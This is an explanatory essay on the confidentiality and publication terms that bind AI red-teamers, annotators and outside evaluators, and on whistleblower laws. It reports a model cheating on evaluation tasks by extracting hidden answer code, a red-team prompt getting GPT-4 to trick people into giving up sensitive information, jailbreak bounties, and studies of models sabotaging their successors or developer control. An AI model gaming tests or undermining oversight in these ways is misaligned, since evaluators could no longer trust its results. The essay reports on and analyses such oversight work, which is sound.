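In September 2023, OpenAI invited applications for its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts in fields from chemistry to law that it could call on throughout a model's development. It offered to pay members for their work on projects and let them discuss general practices and findings with one another. Members could still publish their own research and take other work, but projects were often under NDAs or could "remain confidential for an indefinite period". A member might therefore work as little as five hours in a year and have to keep that work confidential indefinitely. By contrast, the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 include a two-year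 limit on confidentiality for most information.

OpenAI pointed out that it had published many red-teaming findings in blog posts and in system cards, the reports it issues alongside new models. A red-teamer can repeat what a system card contains because it is public. But OpenAI decides what goes in, and if she thinks the card understates a problem she found, she may not be able to explain why without revealing something OpenAI left out.

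In November 2024, some artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, used their access to set up a public page where anyone could make videos with it. OpenAI suspended early access for all testers within hours. In an open letter, the artists complained that hundreds of people were testing the product and providing publicity for free, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before testers could share it. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers didn't have to give feedback, but only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves.

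The artists opened the model to the public, which OpenAI could have objected to under almost any testing agreement. Publishing only the letter would have been a much smaller breach, or perhaps none. Their complaint about approval is more relevant to other testers, because the requirement meant that an artist couldn't freely show her own work, let alone comment on the tool.

OpenAI's biology bug bounties, which pay people who find ways around its safeguards, have some of the strictest terms. OpenAI chose the participants, and their NDA covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. It ran a similar contest for GPT-5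 later that summer.

Public safety is a strong reason to keep a prompt like that secret, but a weaker reason to keep the other findings secret. A participant who beat the safeguards would need permission even to say so, although that statement alone would help an attacker very little once OpenAI had fixed the fault.

### When experts don't know who the client is

Many contributors to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, did not even know at first that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced the benchmark in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, when earlier models had solved almost none. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper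 at about the same time. These contributors learned of OpenAI's role only then, or in the argument that followed in January 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, explained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from revealing OpenAI's funding, or OpenAI's access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI company was funding the work, and it hadn't named the company. Several contributors said they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked, and some weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

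Benchmark authors have a good reason to keep problems secret, because a model can learn the answers if they get into its training data. Hiding the client doesn't prevent this. OpenAI may have wanted to keep competitors from seeing that it was investing in hard mathematical reasoning, but the secrecy kept contributors from deciding whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. It also made the o3 score harder to interpret. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and outsiders had no written agreement to check.

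Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about its arrangement with OpenAI. It promised to be clearer with them from the start about funding, access to data and how clients would use their work. It also said publicly that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, to test whether a model did as well on those as on the rest.

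### Talking about pay and working conditions

In the United States, an NDA can't take away employees' right to discuss their pay. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over wages and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can compare pay with colleagues, organise a petition or describe their working conditions to a journalist. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, investigates complaints and can order an employer to change a rule or reinstate a worker with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages.

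GlobalLogic's raters have relied on this law. In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had barred about 1,800 employees from discussing wages in its internal online forums while letting them discuss other non-work subjects (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters and had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions, said that management deleted posts about working conditions and then fired him for breaking the new policy.

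The union also shared a recording in which a manager encouraged employees to post memes and said pay and days off should be discussed one-on-one. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment. Google said Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their working conditions. The complaint was only an allegation. Levario's role could also matter because the Act excludes supervisors, although leading a team does not automatically make someone a supervisor.

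In September 2025, more raters spoke to the press. According to Goreja's summary of a WIRED report, more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products, most of them at GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs without warning the month before. Many alleged that the layoffs were linked to their raising concerns about pay, job security and conditions. Some feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them. If so, the company might have cut the jobs even without complaints, so the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation. Google again said that the contractor was responsible for its employees.

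The law protects complaints about work much better than complaints about a product. A rater working through Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had five minutes for each fact-checking task. An employee could probably tell a reporter about that limit because it is a working condition. She would have less protection if she published the model's answers, which her employer could claim are confidential. Criticism of the product can lose protection even if it reveals no secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that a television station could fire technicians whose leaflets attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A rater who wants to say that a chatbot is unreliable is therefore safer if she can truthfully connect the problem to rushed or poorly trained staff.

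Few of the specialists who grade frontier models can rely on these protections, because the Act excludes independent contractors. The law treats a contractor as a business selling a service rather than as an employee. Mercor says that all contracts on its platform are independent contractor arrangements. If a physician working through Mercor complained online about her pay rate and the company stopped offering her work, she would probably have no claim under the Act. By contrast, only about a fifth of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, which covered mostly lower-paid raters, were contractors.

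The labour board decides whether someone is a contractor by looking at the actual relationship, including how much control the company has over the work, whatever the company calls them. Clarkson Law Firm filed proposed class actions for workers against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies deliberately misclassified employees as contractors. The suits rely on California employment law, which makes it harder to classify someone as a contractor than the federal Act does, so a win would not automatically give annotators the federal right to discuss their pay.

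The Surge case also made public some client names, which annotators often have to keep confidential. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) names Meta and OpenAI as companies whose projects Surge's annotators worked on. Mercor's and Outlier's rules would forbid their contributors from posting clients' names.

### Silence that no contract requires

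Labenz's account also shows how someone can keep quiet about things a contract may no longer cover. In one of his red-team prompts, he told GPT-4 to trick a person into giving up sensitive information, and the prompt still worked on every version before GPT-4 Turbo. Anyone with an account could have discovered this after the release in March 2023, so it was hardly a secret. Labenz reported it to OpenAI repeatedly but kept it from the public until November.

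He gives two reasons. He didn't want to advertise a criminal use of the model, and he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark as a customer on its website, something his team was proud of. The first reason would have applied even if he had no connection with the company. The second can keep someone quiet even if no contract mentions it. He says his dialogue with OpenAI improved after it removed him from the programme, so the consequences of criticism may have been milder than he feared.

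The survey gives some evidence of the same fear among annotators. AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of their interviewees anonymous to protect them against retaliation. One rater with post-traumatic stress disorder said the worst part of the job was having to stay silent about the effects of disturbing material, because the company could let workers go at any moment. But other workers gave their full names, including Kirn Gill II, who rates search results through the contractor Telus, and Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's platform Mechanical Turk.

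This survey is thin evidence about the experts who test frontier models. The researchers surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' networks after piloting the questions with union members, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, and they may fear losing work more than a virologist with a university salary does. The published results don't show how many people wanted to say something in public but decided against it, or how many blamed an NDA rather than the risk of losing work.

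Experts who have kept quiet about a concern are also hard to identify, because they look the same as experts with nothing to report. Interviewing people who have already decided to talk doesn't solve this problem. An anonymous survey of a broad group of annotators and red-teamers would be more useful. It could ask whether they have ever withheld a concern about a model, and whether they did so because of their contract or because they wanted to be hired again.

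## Publishing an evaluation under the developer's review

Unlike freelance annotators, who can seldom negotiate a contractor's standard terms, an evaluation organisation such as METR can negotiate because developers want credible outsiders to test their models. It usually gets some right to publish, but agreements differ in how much control the developer has over the report. If the agreement requires publication approval, the organisation can publish only if the developer consents to the text. A broad redaction right lets the developer remove any non-public information but not block the report. Some newer terms let the developer remove only limited kinds of information.

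An evaluator can avoid the developer's review by testing a model without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations, most of them marked as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR didn't need permission to test them or publish the results, but it couldn't read internal documents or question staff.

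### When the developer must approve the text

METR's list begins in March 2023 with its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It did this work under NDA and later acknowledged that it had not had enough access to evaluate the models properly. It also had to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the AI companies and would warn the public if it saw something alarming.

By August 2025, when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, it could at least tell readers what kind of material it had left out. Answering questions on LessWrong, Lucas Sato said METR had omitted details and exact wording from its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He added that these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

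METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and gave METR further evidence in writing and in conversation, but METR couldn't publish the company's answers to its checklist of points that it asks companies to confirm. Those answers are hard to replace because outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a released model but can't find out for themselves how the company trained it.

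METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the clearest account of what publication approval means in law. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers. METR noted at the start of its post that it had worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

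The approved text included unfavorable findings. METR caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating undermined METR's main measurement, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR didn't regard either figure as robust.

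METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the draft for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not judge METR's safety conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review, and it remained free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

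That right could extend to METR's conclusions. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Its own measurement was too uncertain to support this, so METR relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion, though it had no reason to block a favorable one. If METR had decided from the same scores that the model did reach the threshold, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish that too, and would have had only the informal understanding to rely on.

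The assurance that METR made no problematic changes also covers only changes made after OpenAI read the draft. An evaluator who knows that lawyers will read her report may leave out a sentence because she expects an argument about it. Nothing suggests that METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the assurance couldn't rule it out.

METR still defended the arrangement. It thought developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that checking a draft for accidental leaks was reasonable. It also preferred to try out ways of doing evaluations first, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. The last reason is a fair argument for a pilot, but METR made it more than three years after its first work on GPT-4.

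In October 2026, Anthropic held an even stronger right to veto an entire METR review or redact any part of it, whether or not that part contained non-public information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses these terms at the top. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback, mostly to wording and clarity, and kept all their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

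### When the developer can remove anything non-public

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The main one was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared METR's findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to the terms METR printed, Anthropic had no veto over either document but could redact any non-public information.

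Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of them.

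In return for Anthropic's right to redact, METR got the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right at the start of the assessment, where it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

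METR's published estimates were still detailed. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

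METR could also describe some of what it learned from staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Readers can examine these results but not most of the evidence METR trusted most.

For the rest, METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR said that the table and the notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

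A description can substitute well for redacted evidence when the evidence is clear, because most experts who saw it would agree with the summary. But METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. An economist or a rival laboratory might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevented them from trying. Brinsa quotes METR as accepting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

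Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR reported this explanation without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### The factor of two

The review of Anthropic's August report shows what an evaluator can achieve when the developer has a broad right to redact. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR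 calculated from these private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

The public sentence was therefore accurate about the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not tell from it that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If that threshold is a factor of two, as the public wording seems to imply, the choice between "not yet" and "roughly" determined whether readers thought the models had crossed it.

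Anthropic could have removed the private wording and the 1.97 as non-public information, and it evidently didn't, which counts in favour of both the arrangement and Anthropic. If it had used that right in full, METR could have been left able to say only that the public version was too confident, and Anthropic could then have disputed this without readers being able to judge who was right.

Anthropic's review also can't have held up the final draft for long, because METR published a week after its staff finished their work at the company. But readers didn't get an outside opinion on the July models until November, almost four months later. Brinsa worries about such delays because a model may finish helping to build its successor before the public learns what the model could do.

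### When the developer has no veto and only narrow redactions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged employee-like access for a team of outside evaluators. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and they get company hardware and a place to work. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

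Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, presumably for the reasons it gave for secrecy in its announcement, which were misuse and the commercial sensitivity of things like computing power and training. At least for now, Anthropic's other outside evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish than the six people from METR.

METR published two documents under the broad redaction right three weeks after Anthropic announced the narrow one. The likely reason is that METR's team began its study on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before the announcement, presumably on terms agreed by then. Jurkovic and colleagues give the same explanation for their own review. Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement, they did not have the access it described, and they expected different terms in future.

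But METR's redaction summaries in the November documents don't give a reason, so there may be another one. The speed of a company's research is among its most sensitive information, and Anthropic may have wanted wider protection for it regardless of what it had agreed elsewhere. METR's next report on the subject should help settle this.

The narrow right might not have saved much of the November evidence. Information that could help competitors move faster is commercially sensitive almost by definition, and much of it would concern computing power and training. But under the broad right, Anthropic needs to show only that a fact is not public, which is true of nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company. Under the narrow one, it has to explain why a fact would help a competitor or a criminal, and METR can disagree. The Slack poll, for example, is not public, but it's hard to see what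 a rival could do with it.

METR has already done something like this with Anthropic's own redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and published its opinion of the five redactions in the public version. The November case is harder because Anthropic was removing passages from METR's report that were often METR's best evidence.

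The table compares the three kinds of control using a hypothetical evaluator who spends two months inside a developer and then drafts a report. She concludes that the company has understated a risk, citing the scores of an unreleased model and a released one that she tested through an ordinary account. She also wants to mention anything important that the company takes out. The first column follows METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, the second its terms for the November documents, and the third Anthropic's October terms.

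| Passage in her draft | Approval of the text | Redaction of anything non-public | Narrow redactions, no veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company understated the risk | The company can block it if it depends on non-public information | She can publish it, unless the wording itself reveals something non-public | She can publish it |
| Score of the unreleased model | The company can block it | The company can remove it | The company can remove it only if it falls within the agreed limits |
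| Score of the released model | She can publish it | She can publish it | She can publish it |
| Note that something important is missing | She needs approval, unless the contract gives her this right | She can publish it if she has the right to limits disclosure, as METR did | She can publish it on the same condition |

The first row is the least certain. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast was both a conclusion and non-public information about Anthropic. Anthropic let METR publish it, but a less willing developer could argue that a broad right to redact non-public information covers such a conclusion. Enough of these redactions would come close to giving the developer a veto.

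### OpenAI's four agreements

By then, companies had also jointly pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed it. As Anthropic summarises the pledge, a company could meet it under any of the terms above, including a full veto.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI cited the accord in connection with its 16 November agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge, and he takes OpenAI's silence about the pledge as a sign that the company is retreating. He still welcomes the agreements, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign.

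All four assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. This arrangement is closest to the broad redaction right, with a possible delay added. For METR it looks like an improvement on the arrangement in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole text. A delay can be reasonable if an assessor has found a fault that criminals could use, since it gives OpenAI time to fix it. It is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct. Because developers replace their models every few months, even a short delay could leave the report covering a model few people still use.

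Transluce has published the most about its terms. If it disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce doesn't explain who makes the final decision if the two still disagree, but in practice OpenAI probably does.

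The committee will also get a complete, unredacted copy of the findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can ask the company questions that the public can't. Transluce has a recognised way to reach the board, whereas Nathan Labenz, when he worried about GPT-4 in 2022, had to find a board member through friends and lost his access for talking to outsiders.

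OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This goes further than METR's right at Anthropic, which concerned redactions. Readers of Transluce's report should be able to see what OpenAI withheld from Transluce as well as what it cut from the text.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much stricter because it covers everything Transluce learns about such a model, even a result that would embarrass nobody. Apollo Research has argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, for example if the model tampers with its successor. If Transluce found signs of that, it could tell the committee but not the public. It might be able to publish later if OpenAI released the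 model, since the model would no longer be internal-only.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study models from training through internal use to see whether the models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment or OpenAI's control over them. It was essential to Apollo that OpenAI let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

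This right may do less against another of Apollo's terms. NPR reported that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't cleared. Apollo can disclose this rule, but it can't tell readers what an employee would have said in a private conversation that never took place. By contrast, METR could at least list the kinds of evidence missing from its November assessment, because it had seen that evidence. Control over access limits what evaluators can learn before they write a report, and disclosing those limits can only partly make up for it.

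OpenAI has a reasonable interest in knowing who talks to outsiders about unreleased products, and a rule like this might keep an employee from accidentally breaching her contract. But METR learned some of what it published about Anthropic by interviewing staff, including a researcher who said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. People may be less willing to say such things if their employer has to know about the conversation first.

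The public will probably learn the least from Goodfire's agreement, because Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish only some of its findings. That may suit Goodfire's work, but it means the word "assessor" covers very different jobs. A reader who sees four names in OpenAI's announcement could easily overestimate how many independent reports will follow.

### Whether these evaluators can act as a check

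Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. The essay appeared in September, a few days after Amodei's pledge and before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is so misleading that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

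Gyges's argument about independence relies on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, and Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But rules about money don't cover friendships, so Gyges's point is a good one.

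The objection also becomes more serious as a developer redacts more. If METR publishes its data, it hardly matters whom its staff socialise with, because a sceptic can redo the analysis. After the November redactions, readers had to take METR's word for what most of the best evidence showed.

The staffing complaint also has some support. Two and a half people over eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, spread across benchmarks, computing power, hiring and interviews at one of the largest AI companies. Six people with ongoing access can do more, but whether that is enough depends on how much they are supposed to check. Amodei's broad pledge included verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing the training process as well as finished models.

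Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor represents a regulator, and the bank can't ask her to leave because it dislikes her report. The October terms stop Anthropic from vetoing what METR writes, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement or decline to renew it. If it did, neither the narrow redaction right nor any right to disclose limits would help METR, except that METR could presumably tell the public it had lost access, which would embarrass Anthropic.

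Evaluators mostly concede this. METR told readers not to rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions. The disagreement is mainly about what to do in the meantime. Apollo sees embedding as a good first step towards urgently needed public assessments. On this view, refusing to take part until a regulator exists would leave the public with only the companies' own reports.

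METR has also been willing to contradict a company in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk was low. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and had enough influence to get Anthropic to revise it. METR then published an updated review to match the revisions it expected, with an appendix on the changes between the two versions, and promised another update if the revised report differed in important ways.

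But these were disagreements about evidence and wording. METR's November review still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low, and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was reassuring overall. A report concluding that a developer should not release a model on which it expects to earn billions would be a harder test. Under OpenAI's June terms, METR would have needed permission to publish such a conclusion if it depended on non-public information. METR would not need permission under Anthropic's October terms, but the company could still cut some of the evidence, and readers would have to decide how far they trusted METR. Transluce's unredacted copy would give a committee of OpenAI's board enough evidence to act on. Outside the company, only a regulator, a court or a parliament could demand to see as much evidence.

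## Reporting a concern to a regulator

An expert who thinks a model is dangerous may want to report it to an authority before a court or parliament asks what she saw. OpenAI's published exceptions clause allows only disclosures that a law or court order requires, and hardly any law requires a private person to report a dangerous chatbot. Her right to report one therefore has to come from outside the contract.

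An expert who reports a concern to a regulator needs protection against a lawsuit for breaking her NDA and against retaliation, such as the developer ending her contract or her contractor company no longer offering her work. Few laws give both protections to someone who isn't the developer's employee.

### Seven laws compared

| Law | Does it cover outside experts? | Which concerns count? | Whom can she tell? | What if someone retaliates? |
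|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Yes, any individual, including unpaid testers and evaluation staff | A suspected violation of law | A federal, state or local official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | No remedy; it only blocks liability under trade secret law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Yes, any individual | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC can fine anyone who obstructs her; under a related law, employees can sue for reinstatement and double back pay |
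| SB 53 (California), in force since January 2026 | No, only employees | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Court orders, legal fees and probably damages |
| RAISE Act (New York), in force from January 2027 | It has no whistleblower protection. The state's general law covers contractors, but probably not unpaid testers or an evaluator's staff against the developer | Under the general law, a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Under the general law, a supervisor or a public body | Under the general law, reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty and sometimes punitive damages |
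| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US), still a bill | Contractors, yes; unpaid testers and evaluation staff, doubtful | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, including the self-employed, volunteers and suppliers' staff | A breach of the AI Act or of other EU rules on the Directive's list | An internal channel, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Each country sets the remedies, which must include compensation and interim relief |
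| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Many agency workers, yes; volunteers and people running their own business, no. Evaluation staff have rights mainly against their own employer | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, and danger to anyone's health or safety, among others | The employer, a listed regulator, a member of Parliament or a lawyer; others in limited cases | Uncapped compensation from an employment tribunal |

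### Trade secrets and securities law

The trade-secret immunity, which Congress created in 2016, protects an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't claim legal fees or extra damages for wilful misuse from that person. The published excerpts of OpenAI's contracts don't mention the immunity, but the full contracts may.

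The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of contract. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported wrongdoing to the authorities, because enforcing it would harm the public, but an expert would learn whether her judge agreed only after the developer sued her. The immunity also doesn't cover reports to foreign officials, including those at the European AI Office. It protects individuals, so a METR researcher could use it, but METR itself, which signs the agreement with the developer, probably couldn't.

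SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The individual doesn't have to be an employee. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over agreements that let its clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC on their own initiative. OpenAI's exceptions clause, read alone, makes almost the same distinction.

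The rule covers only securities law. A red-teamer could use it if she believed a developer had told investors a model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. The developer can be a private company, because the ban on defrauding investors doesn't depend on a stock market listing. But a red-teamer usually sees the model and not what the company told investors, so she may be unable to tell whether it misled them.

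### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI in 2024. In May, the news site Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from these agreements. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements.

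They alleged that the agreements had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made employees give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to large penalties. They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements containing NDAs, to have the company tell current and former staff about their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

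The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have found nothing wrong, lost interest or never finished. The exit terms changed because of the publicity in May, before the complaint became public, so the complaint didn't cause that change.

The complaint was about employees, but the rule covers anyone a developer asks to sign an NDA. An annotator's agreement with a contractor company could also breach it, and the company would be responsible because the rule applies to anyone who obstructs reporting to the regulator.

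### Whether SB 53 reaches outside experts

California's SB 53 is the law most directly aimed at people with concerns about frontier models, but it almost certainly does not protect outside experts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or to retaliate against one who does. It defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Much of what red-teamers and evaluators do fits that description, but they usually aren't employees.

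Legislators deliberately left contractors out of SB 53's whistleblower protections. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts named contractors and that the bill's sponsor could not later recall key details of the last-minute changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the legislative session ended, lists the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It also lists the removal of a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

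An evaluator might still argue that she is a covered employee, because the definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. A METR researcher is an employee of METR, and assessing these risks is her job, so she could say that a developer's NDA with METR may not stop her from going to the Attorney General. The argument would be slightly stronger for an assessor who works in the developer's office, since developers can satisfy their duty to inform covered employees of their rights by posting a notice at the workplace.

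The argument is still weak, because the section reads as a set of duties that an employer owes its own staff, and the committee's list shows what the legislature intended. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. The institute does think a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could try to persuade a court that she is really an employee, but few physicians who grade answers for ten hours a week could do that.

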